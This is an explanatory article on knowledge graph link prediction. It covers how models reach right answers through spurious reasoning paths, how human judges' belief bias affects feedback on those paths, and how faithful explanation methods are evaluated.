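# Using human feedback to check and correct how knowledge graph models reason

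## Knowledge graphs, link prediction and right answers reached for wrong reasons

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities, such as people, countries or machine parts, and its links are named relations between them. Each fact is a triple of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Hungary, inRegion, Central Europe). Large public knowledge graphs such as DBpedia and YAGO cover millions of entities. Search engines, recommendation systems and question-answering programs use graphs like these.

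All of these graphs have gaps. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) cites estimates that 75% of the people in Freebase, another large public graph, have no nationality listed and that 60% of the people in DBpedia have no birthplace listed. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) points out that a triple may be missing because it is false or because nobody has entered it.

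Link prediction, also known as knowledge graph completion, is the task of predicting facts missing from a knowledge graph. A link predictor takes a query with an empty slot, such as (Hungary, inContinent, ?), and ranks the entities in the graph as candidates for the slot. Some link predictors also output the chain of facts that led to each answer. A person who knows the subject can judge whether the chain makes sense, and developers can use such judgements to correct the model. Correction is needed because a link predictor can give right answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

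### A graph small enough to read

Wehner (2026), in *Explainable and Interactive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, illustrates the problem with a graph of five triples:

- (Hungary, inRegion, Central Europe)
- (Central Europe, regionInContinent, Europe)
- (Hungary, neighborOf, Slovenia)
- (Slovenia, inRegion, Central Europe)
- (Hungary, consumesPepperFrom, Europe)

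The triple (Hungary, inContinent, Europe) is missing. A program can still get from Hungary to Europe by following links, first to Central Europe and from there to Europe. Such a chain of existing triples, running from the head entity to the answer, is a reasoning path. Replacing the entities in the path with variables turns it into a rule:

inContinent(X, Y) ← inRegion(X, Z) and regionInContinent(Z, Y)

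The rule means that X is in continent Y if X is in some region Z and Z is in Y. The part to the right of the arrow is the body of the rule. Unlike the path, which is only about Hungary, the rule also applies to Poland and Japan.

### How link predictors reach an answer

**Embedding models** represent every entity and relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and compute a plausibility score for a triple from its three vectors. In TransE, an early and simple embedding model, the head vector plus the relation vector should be close to the tail vector. In Wehner's two-dimensional example, Klara is (0, 1), worksAt is (2.5, −0.5) and BMW is (2.5, 0.5). Klara plus worksAt equals BMW exactly, so the triple (Klara, worksAt, BMW) gets the best possible score. Real models use far longer vectors. Training adjusts the numbers until triples from the graph score higher than corrupted ones. Embedding models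 handle large graphs well, but they give the user a ranked list of entities without explaining the order, unless a separate method reconstructs an explanation afterwards.

**Rule learners** search the graph for rules like the one above. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) describes how a leading system, AnyBURL, does this. The program takes random walks through the graph, turns each walk into a rule by replacing entities with variables, and scores the rule by counting. The score, called confidence, is the number of cases in which the graph contains both the rule's body and its conclusion, divided by the number in which it contains the body. If the body of the region rule matches 50 pairs of country and continent, and the graph lists the continent for 45 of them, the confidence is 0.9. AnyBURL estimates this ratio from a sample. When several rules lead to the same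 candidate, the candidate gets the highest of their scores.

The learned rules are easy to read. On a benchmark graph of countries, regions and continents, the system in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) learned that a place in a region also lies in whatever contains that region, with a confidence of 0.90, and that a country lies wherever its neighbour lies, with a confidence of 0.63. Because rules refer to no particular entity, they also work for entities that join the graph after training, an advantage that *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) stresses. But Eiter and colleagues put typical rule sets in the order of millions, more than any expert could read through. A person can check the rule behind one answer, but this covers only a small part of the model.

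**Models that walk the graph** answer a query by moving from node to node. The standard example is MINERVA, which Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*. For (Hungary, inContinent, ?), the walker starts at Hungary. At each step, a neural network takes in the query, the current node and the route so far, and assigns a probability to every outgoing link. The walker follows one of them or stays where it is. After a fixed number of steps, the node it has reached is its answer. To rank possible answers, the program keeps up to 50 promising walks and orders their end points by the probability of the walk. Das and colleagues present the path as a record of where the prediction came from. It does show the route the walker took, but the reasons the network rated one link above another are hidden in its weights.

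*Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) divides the field differently, treating graph neural networks as a separate category. These networks pool information from an entity's whole neighbourhood and have recently achieved strong results. The paper also notes that walkers perform worse in sparse graphs, where few paths connect the head to the answer.

### Scoring the answers

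To compare link predictors, researchers hide some true triples, turn each into a query and record where the model ranks the missing entity. Two common summary measures are mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, and Hits@1, which is the share of queries for which the correct answer ranks first.

Suppose a model answers three queries and places the correct entity at ranks 1, 2 and 4. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the MRR is 1.75 ÷ 3 = 0.583. One of the three correct answers came first, so Hits@1 is 0.333. MRR is most sensitive at the top of the list. Falling from first to second place lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. Some queries have several correct answers, such as the seven countries that border Hungary. Evaluators usually remove the other known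 correct answers from the list before they compute the rank, so a model isn't penalised for placing Austria above Slovakia.

Neither figure depends on how the model chose the entity, so a link predictor with an MRR of 1 could have chosen every answer for reasons that make no sense.

### Two ways from Hungary to Europe

In the five-triple graph there are two short paths that answer (Hungary, inContinent, ?):

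- Hungary → inRegion → Central Europe → regionInContinent → Europe
- Hungary → consumesPepperFrom → Europe

Both paths end at the correct answer, and every step in them is a true fact in the graph, so a checker who verified the triples one at a time would pass both. But only the path through Central Europe supports the conclusion. Where a country buys its pepper has no bearing on which continent it is in, so the pepper path is spurious, meaning that it reaches the right answer through irrelevant facts. To see that its steps don't support the conclusion, the checker has to know what "in a continent" means, and the graph does not contain that knowledge.

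Pepper is an invented case, but the same pattern occurs in real data. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that was asked how the actor Chuck Connors died. The model correctly answered "natural causes", but it reached that answer by a path that ran through Los Angeles as a place of birth and death. The path often leads to the right answer because many people in the graph were born and died in that city and most deaths are natural, but it contains no information about how Connors himself died.

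### Why training does not weed out the spurious path

MINERVA learns by trial and error. A walk receives a reward of 1 if it ends on the correct entity and 0 otherwise. The walk through Central Europe and the pepper walk both end on Europe, so both receive 1. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of the steps in rewarded walks. This calculation does not depend on what the links along the way mean, and MINERVA has no correct paths to imitate because the training data contain only triples.

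Which path the walker learns therefore depends heavily on chance, and it probably won't be a correct one. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018) observe in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* that a graph usually contains more spurious paths to an answer than correct ones. The walker tends to find a spurious path first, receives a reward for it, and then explores more in that direction. Entities with very many links make this problem worse.

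Lin and colleagues tried to counter this by blocking a random selection of outgoing links at each training step, which forced the walker to try other routes. They also gave partial credit for answers that were missing from the graph but that an embedding model rated as plausible. These changes improved accuracy, with MRR on FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, rising from 0.293 for MINERVA to 0.407. But a spurious path that ends on the right entity still earns the full reward under this scheme. When Lv and colleagues had paths from the improved model labelled by hand, more than 60% were unreasonable.

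Rule learners are open to the same error, because confidence measures only how often a rule succeeds. If every country in the training data buys its pepper from its own continent, the rule "X is in Y if X consumes pepper from Y" succeeds wherever the graph lists the continent, and its confidence is at least as high as the region rule's. Embedding models fit their vectors to any regularity that helps separate true triples from corrupted ones, including the pepper pattern, and they provide no path in which the user could notice the error.

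The same problem occurs in models that combine neural networks with logical rules, where researchers call it a "reasoning shortcut". *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines reasoning shortcuts as cases where a model fits the training labels as well as any model could but gets the underlying concepts wrong. Its example is a network that sees pictures of two digits and learns only from their sum. The network can read every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2 and still match every training label. Such a shortcut is already an optimum of the training objective, so further training on the same labels does not push the model away from it. Likewise, more triples of the same sort would only confirm the pepper path.

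### What happens when the data change

A spurious path works only while the coincidence behind it holds. The path about Chuck Connors depends on most people in the graph having died naturally. If it were applied to a database of soldiers killed in war, it would still return "natural causes". The usual test on held-out data does not reveal this problem, because the held-out triples come from the same graph and contain the same coincidence.

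To expose the failure, Wehner built a dataset by adding the pepper relation to the hardest version of the benchmark of countries, regions and continents. The relation links each country to its correct continent in the training and validation data, but to a wrong one in the test data. Wehner named the dataset Clever Hans Countries, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. When queried for Israel's continent, a trained MINERVA gave a probability of 0.91 to the path Israel → consumesPepperFrom → Africa. It gave 0.02 to a sound path that reaches Asia through neighbouring Lebanon and the region of West Asia. MINERVA's MRR over the whole test set was 0.23, compared with 0.49 on the original version of the benchmark.

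The drop doesn't cleanly measure the damage, because Wehner also split the catch-all relation locatedIn into three more specific ones at the same time, which could move the scores by itself. NeuralLP, a neural rule learner, scored about as badly without the pepper relation (0.05) as with it (0.08). The evidence against NeuralLP is in its rules, where the pepper rule had a weight of 0.72. The embedding models improved, from about 0.05 or less to between 0.29 and 0.39.

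Those low starting figures are odd. On the easiest task in the original benchmark, Wehner reports an MRR of 0.04 for the embedding model DistMult and 0.05 for ConvE, another embedding model. Neither is far above the score of about 0.02 expected from a random ordering of the 272 entities. Das and colleagues had found both models close to perfect on that task, with scores of 97.9 and 100 out of 100. They used a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but Wehner's figures may reflect the set-up as much as the models. The example paths and rules are better evidence than the scores, because they show directly that two quite different link predictors put most of their weight on an easy irrelevant route when a longer relevant one was available.

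### Bringing people in

The training data cannot separate the two paths to Europe, but a person who knows what a continent is can quickly supply the missing information. Wehner describes this as a repeating cycle in which the model explains its predictions, people respond to the explanations, and developers build the responses into the model. The people judging must first agree on what makes a path acceptable, or their answers will lead to conflicting changes in the model. After each change, somebody has to check the reasoning itself, because on unchanged data a model that still relies on pepper can score as well as one that does not.

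## What counts as a valid inference, and how well people recognise one

Someone judging a reasoning path can ask whether its facts guarantee the answer, whether each step bears on the question, whether paths of this kind usually lead to right answers, or merely whether the path reads naturally. A path can pass one of these tests and fail another, so judges who apply different tests can disagree about it without any of them making a mistake.

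### Guarantee and relevance

Logicians call an inference valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Wehner takes this definition from a logic textbook by Irving Copi and applies it to knowledge graphs, where a path is valid if its answer cannot be false when all its steps are true. Wehner then restates the definition as requiring each step to be relevant to the conclusion, but neither requirement implies the other.

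A path can guarantee its answer even if some of its steps are irrelevant. Suppose a walker goes from Hungary to neighbouring Slovenia, back to Hungary, and then through Central Europe to Europe. The detour is irrelevant, but if all the steps are true, Hungary must be in Europe, because extra premises never make a valid inference invalid. A path may also not guarantee its answer even when every step is relevant. If a country borders a European country, that is a good reason to think it is in Europe too, but not a proof.

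Strictly speaking, even the direct path through Central Europe is incomplete. It links Hungary to Central Europe by one relation and Central Europe to Europe by another. Drawing a conclusion about a third relation, inContinent, requires a premise that connects all three, namely that whatever lies in a region also lies in the continent that contains the region. Most people supply this premise without noticing, because it is part of what "in" means. But the pepper path also becomes formally valid if the judge adds the premise that every country buys its pepper from its own continent. So the judge has to find the missing premise and decide whether it holds because of what the relations mean or only happens to fit the data.

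### Neighbours in other continents and grandfathers who are grandmothers

Wehner does not hold to the strict definition in practice. For each relation in the test graphs, the thesis lists regions of interest, which are path patterns that Wehner declared valid in advance from knowledge of the subject. A program can then stand in for a human judge by checking whether a path matches one of the patterns, and the same patterns later serve to score the model's reasoning. For the location of a country there are two:

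- Country → locatedIn → Region → locatedIn → Continent
- Country → neighbourOf → Country → locatedIn → Continent

The neighbour pattern has exceptions. Israel borders Egypt, which is in Africa, but Israel is in Asia. The path from Israel through Egypt to Africa consists of true facts and matches a region of interest, but it ends on the wrong continent. By Copi's definition, one such case makes the pattern invalid. The route from Israel through Lebanon and West Asia to Asia, which MINERVA passed over in favour of the pepper path, also relies on a neighbour. It ends on the right continent because Lebanon happens to be in Asia too.

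The exceptions to the neighbour rule are worth tolerating because two of the three tasks in the countries benchmark depend on it. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, which used the benchmark in 2017, acknowledges that the rule "will not always hold". In the middle task, the researchers delete the continent and region of every test country, so a model can only get to the continent through a neighbour. In the hardest task, they also delete the continents of many of the neighbours, so the model may have to go through a neighbour's neighbour. A judge who insisted on a guarantee would have to reject every geographical path to a right answer in both tasks. Wehner's working standard is closer to "a sensible person would reason this way", which is defensible but is not the definition in the thesis.

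The gap between the two standards causes trouble when judges have to rank paths. Wehner assumes that people prefer a right answer reached validly to a right answer reached invalidly, and prefer either to a wrong answer reached invalidly. This ranking omits wrong answers reached validly. That is not a problem under Copi's definition, because a valid inference from true facts cannot end in a falsehood, but under the looser standard the path through Egypt is such a case. The program that replaces the judge prefers paths that match a region of interest and prefers right answers to wrong ones. These two preferences would conflict if it had to compare the path through Egypt with a pepper path that ended on Asia.

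Wehner uses family relationships for a different kind of example. An expert might want to teach a model that a father's father is a grandfather, a rule with no exceptions. But if the graph has only a hasParent relation and no hasFather relation, the closest available rule is that a parent's parent is a grandfather, and a model that follows it can answer with a grandmother. In a complete family tree, two of a person's four grandparents are grandfathers, so the rule is right half the time. If the graph contains no other information about sex, no path in it can be more accurate.

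A judge may not notice that a path lacks a fact the answer depends on. Most people would accept the path Anna → hasParent → Ben → hasParent → Carl as showing that Carl is Anna's grandfather, because they infer from Carl's name that he is a man. The path doesn't state his sex. If developers then train the model on this approval, they reinforce a rule that will also return grandmothers as grandfathers when applied to other people.

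### Counting how often a rule succeeds

Rule learners measure reliability by confidence, which is the share of a rule's matches in which the graph also contains the conclusion. Four countries are enough to show what this number can and cannot do. Apply the neighbour rule to Hungary, Lebanon, Israel and Egypt, and suppose that the graph lists one continent for each country:

- Hungary borders only European countries, so the rule gives Europe, which is right.
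- Lebanon borders only Asian countries, so the rule gives Asia, which is right.
- Israel borders several Asian countries and Egypt, so the rule gives Asia, which is right, and Africa, which is wrong.
- Egypt borders Libya, Sudan and Israel, so the rule gives Africa, which is right, and Asia, which is wrong.

The neighbour rule produces six pairs of country and continent, four of them correct, so its confidence is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Suppose that each of the four countries buys its pepper from its own continent. The pepper rule then produces four pairs, all correct, so its confidence is 1, the same as the region rule's. A program that ranks rules by confidence places the pepper rule level with the region rule and above the neighbour rule, even though the neighbour rule bears on the question and the pepper rule does not.

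Low confidence doesn't show that a rule is invalid, either. If nobody has entered Lebanon's continent in the graph, the confidence of the region rule falls to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, even though its conclusion about Lebanon is correct.

Systems also differ in what they mean by "confidence". *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* gives the neighbour rule a confidence of 0.63. Its system learns each rule as a set of vectors, then translates each vector into the nearest relation name in the graph. The confidence is the similarity between vector and name at the worst match in the rule. So 0.63 measures how closely the printed rule resembles what the system learned, and doesn't mean that 63% of neighbouring countries share a continent.

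Confidence is calculated only from the graph at hand, so even if the pepper rule never fails there, it may fail in later use. This is a problem even if a predictor only has to be reliable. Trade can change within a year, and Wehner built such a change into the altered benchmark. The link between a country's region and its continent can't change in this way. When people judge relevance, they draw on knowledge of why a regularity holds, and therefore of whether it is likely to continue.

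Naturalness is the loosest of the standards, though it was the one researchers asked about when they collected judgements on paths in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. Suppose a model answers that Klara lives in Munich because she works at BMW, which has its headquarters there. The path reads naturally and the answer may well be right, but Klara could work at the plant in Leipzig. The detour from Hungary through Slovenia and back guarantees its answer, even though it reads badly.

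### Accepting an argument because its conclusion is true

Whatever standard of validity they apply, people tend to make the mistake of accepting an argument if they believe its conclusion and rejecting it if they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias and usually study it with syllogisms, which are short arguments that draw a conclusion about two categories from two premises.

In the standard experiment, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic to read short passages on current affairs, assume that everything in them was true, and decide whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Each passage contained the two premises of a syllogism. One argument, slightly reworded, was that no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things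 are not cigarettes. This argument is valid. If the subjects of the premises are swapped, so that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, the same conclusion no longer follows, because every addictive thing could still be a cigarette. The swapped premises instead imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe.

This let the experimenters vary validity and believability separately. A different group had rated the conclusions for believability beforehand on a seven-point scale. The believable ones scored near the top, and the unbelievable ones averaged about one point below the middle.

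The students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. They judged validity correctly 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

Two further experiments in the same paper tested other explanations. In the second, some of the 64 students saw the premises without the surrounding passage and some didn't have to explain themselves, but the pattern was the same in every group. In the third, the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the information given, and the bias remained. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, repeated the task with 80 students and found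 the same pattern, though with more errors on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The table gives the percentage of arguments students accepted as valid.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, first (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 1983, second (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 1983, third (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
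| 1999 (80 students) | 74 | 59 | 70 | 29 |

In the four experiments, students accepted between 66% and 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions (third column). This is worrying for anyone who collects judgements of reasoning paths, because a spurious path with a right answer is an argument of this kind. The premises of the invalid syllogisms in these experiments were also consistent with their conclusions but failed to establish them, as is true of most spurious paths.

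The comparison is limited because the students had no training in logic, and because syllogisms depend on words such as "some" and "no", whereas someone judging paths mostly needs to know what the relations mean. The pepper example would mislead hardly anyone. The path that explained Chuck Connors's death through Los Angeles is more likely to mislead people because it looks like a biographical argument.

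### A lower threshold or worse reasoning?

Psychologists agree that belief bias exists but disagree about what it consists of. In the first experiment, people accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable, but accepted valid ones 38 percentage points more often when it was not. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) describes two main explanations. One is that people examine the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and rely on belief when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. Both explanations imply that people reason less well about conclusions they believe.

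The percentages may mislead, however. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains the distinction between sensitivity and response bias, which comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical model of yes-or-no judgements. In this model, each argument gives a person some impression of strength, and the person says "valid" if the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that valid and invalid arguments give. Response bias is where the person sets the threshold. Suppose the distance is 0.65 standard deviations. A lenient person who accepts 75% of invalid arguments will accept about 91% of valid ones, a gap of 16 points. A stricter person who accepts 40% of invalid arguments will accept about 65% of valid ones, a gap of 25 points. The gaps differ even though both people are equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid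 ones.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) applied this model to 22 studies with 993 participants, who had rated how sure they were of each judgement. Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the margin of error. On average, then, belief changes how willing people are to say "valid" but not how well they spot validity.

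That ability is modest. A sensitivity of 0.65 corresponds to picking the valid argument out of a pair about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. It was also modest in a separate online experiment by Trippas and colleagues that used arguments about letters, which nobody has beliefs about. People picked the valid argument from a pair 64% of the time and from a set of four 38% of the time.

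The effect of believability also differs between people. For 182 participants in one of the studies, the researchers had scores on a test of three trick questions, such as how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days (the answer is 100 days). Participants who had solved at least one question were more sensitive to validity overall, but their sensitivity fell from 1.38 with unbelievable conclusions to 0.91 with believable ones. For those who had solved none, it was about 0.5 in both cases. If the same holds for reasoning paths, careful judges will still do better than careless ones, but they will do worst on paths with familiar, true answers.

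A more basic objection is that these experiments set the wrong standard. Evans et al. (2015), in *Uncertain deduction*, argue that tasks in which people must assume the premises and call everything true or false poorly reflect real-world reasoning, where premises are uncertain. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, add that theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic don't need the contrast between logic and belief. The objection has some merit for knowledge graphs, since many useful paths, including those through neighbouring countries, make their answers likely but not certain.

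But judges have the same problem under the probabilistic standard, by which a path supports its answer if its facts make the answer more probable than it would otherwise be. If someone is already certain that Hungary is in Europe, no path can raise the probability further. To assess the path, they have to imagine not knowing the answer, which people in the belief-bias experiments found hard.

### Whether to show the answer beside the path

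If believing an answer lowers everyone's threshold for accepting the reasoning behind it, extra judges will not help much, because most of them know the same true answers and will err in the same direction. Comparing two paths is safer if both end on the same answer, because a lower threshold then favours both equally and should not affect which one the judge prefers. This follows from Trippas and colleagues' finding about syllogisms, and it needs testing on reasoning paths. If the paths end on different answers, the judge can choose the more believable answer and ignore the steps.

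The order in which people see the material also matters. When Evans and colleagues had students think aloud, those who began with the premises were less biased. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, 30% of these students followed their belief, compared with 70% of those who mentioned only the conclusion. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, the figures were 54% and 73%.

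Lambell and colleagues tried to produce this difference by printing the conclusion above the premises for half of their students and below them for the rest. Belief had much the same effect in both groups, but the effect of validity differed. Students who saw the premises first accepted 79% of valid arguments and 56% of invalid ones. Those who saw the conclusion first accepted 54% of valid arguments and 43% of invalid ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When the conclusion was believable, the conclusion-first group accepted slightly more invalid arguments (63%) than valid ones (59%). With only 40 students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason to show the steps before the answer.

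The answer is the last entity in a reasoning path, so hiding it from the judge takes more than moving a line of text. A developer could cover that entity, or replace all the entities with variables and show the judge the rule. Both measures keep the relation names, which the judge needs, but neither will remove belief bias completely. Most people will guess which entity comes after Central Europe, and Lambell and colleagues note that the bias also appears when people draw their own conclusions from the premises.

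*Debiasing by instruction* (1994) reports three experiments and concludes that elaborate instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it. In the first two, stressing logical necessity was not enough. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona, Macchi and colleagues obtained a large improvement in accuracy by rewording the task, though they warn that earlier successes had failed to replicate. The form of the reply may also matter. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes*, people who had learned about the law of large numbers showed no belief bias when they justified their assessments of everyday arguments in writing, but still showed it when they used rating scales.

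It also seems sensible to ask about the answer and the steps separately, but the replies will not be fully independent. In the five experiments in *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (2011), people judged either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Believability affected their judgements of logic, but logic affected their judgements of believability more strongly.

### An instruction for judges

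The draft below applies these findings. Nobody has tested its wording, so anyone who adopts it should first try it on paths already known to be valid or invalid.

> A computer program answered the question at the top by following the chain of facts below it. A grey box covers its answer, which is the last name in the chain. Take every fact in the chain as true. (1) Pretend that you know nothing about the subject except these facts and what the words mean. Would the name under the box have to be the right answer? Choose "it would have to be", "probably, with exceptions" or "the facts don't bear on it", and give your reason in one sentence. Before you choose "it would have to be", try to think of a case in which steps of the same kind lead to a wrong answer. (2) Now remove the box. Is the answer right? Choose "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and do not change your reply to the first question.

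Applied to four paths, two of them about Hungary's continent and two about Israel's, the instruction should produce these replies:

| Path | Do the steps support the answer? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary → inRegion → Central Europe → regionInContinent → Europe | It would have to be | Yes |
| Hungary → consumesPepperFrom → Europe | The facts don't bear on it | Yes |
| Israel → neighborOf → Lebanon → inContinent → Asia | Probably, with exceptions | Yes |
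| Israel → neighborOf → Egypt → inContinent → Africa | Probably, with exceptions | No |

The two paths from Israel get the same first reply because their steps are of the same kind. A judge who marks down only the one through Egypt is judging the answer rather than the steps. In the grandfather example, the box would also hide Carl's name, which is a clue that he is a man, so the judge would be more likely to notice that a parent's parent may be a grandmother. If judges could only call a path good or bad, some would pass the pepper path for its answer and others would fail it for its steps, and the developers would not know which of the two each judge had assessed.

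## Getting the model's reasoning into a form people can check

The draft instruction for judges assumes that the model supplies a chain of facts. Models that follow paths through the graph do this, and so do rule learners once someone replaces the variables in their rules with specific entities. Embedding models need a separate program to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. That explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and if so, correcting the explanation will not correct the model.

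### Six kinds of explanation

The table shows six ways to explain the prediction that Hungary is in Europe.

| Form | What the judge sees | What the judge can correct | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked path | Hungary → Central Europe → Europe | The route | Why the network chose each link |
| Learned rule | Whatever is in a region is in that region's continent | The rule, for all countries at once | Other rules that give the same answer |
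| Influential training triples | (Hungary, inRegion, Central Europe) and (Poland, inContinent, Europe) | A false or irrelevant triple | How the triples combine to give the answer |
| Connecting subgraph | The path through Central Europe, plus Slovenia's links to Hungary and the region | Individual links | Which links mattered most |
| Analogous case | Poland, which is also in Central Europe, is in Europe | A bad comparison | What makes the two cases similar to the model |
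| Counterfactual | If Hungary were in East Asia, the model would answer "Asia" | A change that should not have altered the answer | Facts that cannot change the answer on their own |

Wehner compares most of these forms as a basis for feedback. Paths and subgraphs work well because experts can easily judge concrete facts, though both can grow long in a dense graph. Correcting a rule fixes many cases at once but may spoil others. Counterfactuals mainly teach the model what to avoid. Analogies can reveal where a model generalises too far. For example, if the model predicts how SARS-CoV-2 enters cells, a virologist will probably accept a comparison with SARS-CoV-1 but can reject one with influenza C. Some methods instead give each triple a numerical weight, which is hard to act on because no expert knows whether the right weight is 1.1 or 1.05. Wehner bases these judgements on argument and did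 not compare the forms in an experiment.

A subgraph can also supply a condition that a path lacks. *KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model predicting that the retailers Alibaba and JD.com are competitors. A path shows that both invest in retail, which two companies on different continents could do without competing. The subgraph adds that both are in China.

### Faithful or plausible

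An explanation is faithful if it shows what the prediction depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one quality without the other. *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an embedding model predicted that Angela is Marco's sister. A method called Gradient Rollback, which tracks how much each training triple changes the model's vectors during training, listed the five most influential triples. One of them was that Charlotte is Colin's sister. This explains nothing to a human reader, but it may still have influenced the prediction, because every triple about sisters helps to shape the vector for that relation. A path through Pierre, whose daughter is Angela and whose son is Marco, is far more convincing, whether or not the model made much use of it.

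To correct a model, people first need a faithful explanation, one that shows what the model actually relied on. If the model relies on where Hungary buys its pepper but the explanation cites Central Europe, the judge will accept the explanation and miss the fault. People must also be able to understand the explanation. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that a printout of all the weights in a neural network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it.

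### How KGEPrisma explains an embedding model

KGEPrisma, Wehner's own method, relies on the assumption that entities with similar vectors have similar surroundings in the graph. Applied to the prediction (Hungary, inContinent, Europe), it works in five steps:

1. **Find similar triples.** For a simple model such as TransE, the program joins the vectors of Hungary, inContinent and Europe into one long vector. It then looks for the training triples whose joined vectors are closest. Wehner used the nearest 40. One of them might be (Poland, inContinent, Europe). The program keeps only the pair of entities, here Poland and Europe.
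2. **Make true and false pairs.** A pair counts as true if the training graph links it by inContinent. For each true pair, the program makes a false one by swapping one of the entities, such as Poland and Asia.
3. **Collect patterns.** The program walks along the links around each pair and replaces the entities it meets with their types. The walk from Poland through Central Europe to Europe becomes "inRegion(Head, Region) and regionInContinent(Region, Tail)". Wehner calls such a pattern a clause. The program also records how often each clause occurs. If the walks around a pair produce 50 clauses and 5 of them are this one, its frequency is 0.1.
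4. **Select the telling patterns.** A small, readable model learns to separate the true pairs from the false ones by their clause frequencies. Pairs whose vectors are closer to those of the prediction count for more. The clauses that do most to separate the pairs become the explanation. Wehner tried three such models: a set of decision trees, a linear model (K-Lasso) and a method that also detects nonlinear dependencies (HSIC-Lasso).
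5. **Fill in the names.** The program can present a selected clause as a rule, as a path from Hungary to Europe, or as an analogy with the matching path from Poland.

A weakness of the fourth step is that the labels "true" and "false" come from the training graph, not from the embedding model's scores. The embedding model affects only which pairs the program selects and how much each one counts. If every country buys its pepper from its own continent, the pepper clause separates the pair (Poland, Europe) from the pair (Poland, Asia) just as well as the region clause does. The program therefore cannot tell from the labels which clause the embedding model relied on.

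Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, labels a fact true if the embedding model's score for it exceeds a threshold. A rule miner then looks for rules that predict these labels, and a simple classifier learns how much weight to give each rule. Galárraga measured how closely the rules and classifier together imitate the embedding model. On FB15k-237, general rules scored between 0.66 and 0.72 for three embedding models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the rules could also name particular entities, as in "whoever has English nationality speaks English", the scores rose to between 0.93 and 0.98. A judge could correct many cases at once with the general rules, but those rules described the model's behavior less accurately.

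### Deleting the evidence

Researchers usually check faithfulness with a removal test. They pick predictions the model gets right, delete the facts cited in the explanations, retrain the model and measure how far the correct answers fall. A large fall suggests the predictions depended on the deleted facts. Because retraining is slow, some explainers only estimate the new score while searching for facts to cite.

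Wehner used 20 predictions that ranked the correct answer first, retrained each model from scratch and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the MRR after retraining, and a lower MRR means a more faithful explanation. WN18RR is a graph of English words, and Kinship records family relations among 104 members of the Alyawarra people in Australia. The AnyBURL explainer cites facts that make a high-confidence rule apply. The table gives ranges for KGEPrisma because it has three selection methods.

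| What was deleted | DistMult, FB15k-237 | TransE, FB15k-237 | TransE, WN18RR | TransE, Kinship | ConvE, Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| A random path nearby | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Facts from the AnyBURL explainer | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Facts from Kelpie | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Facts from KGEPrisma | 0.00–0.34 | 0.95 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.65–0.72 |

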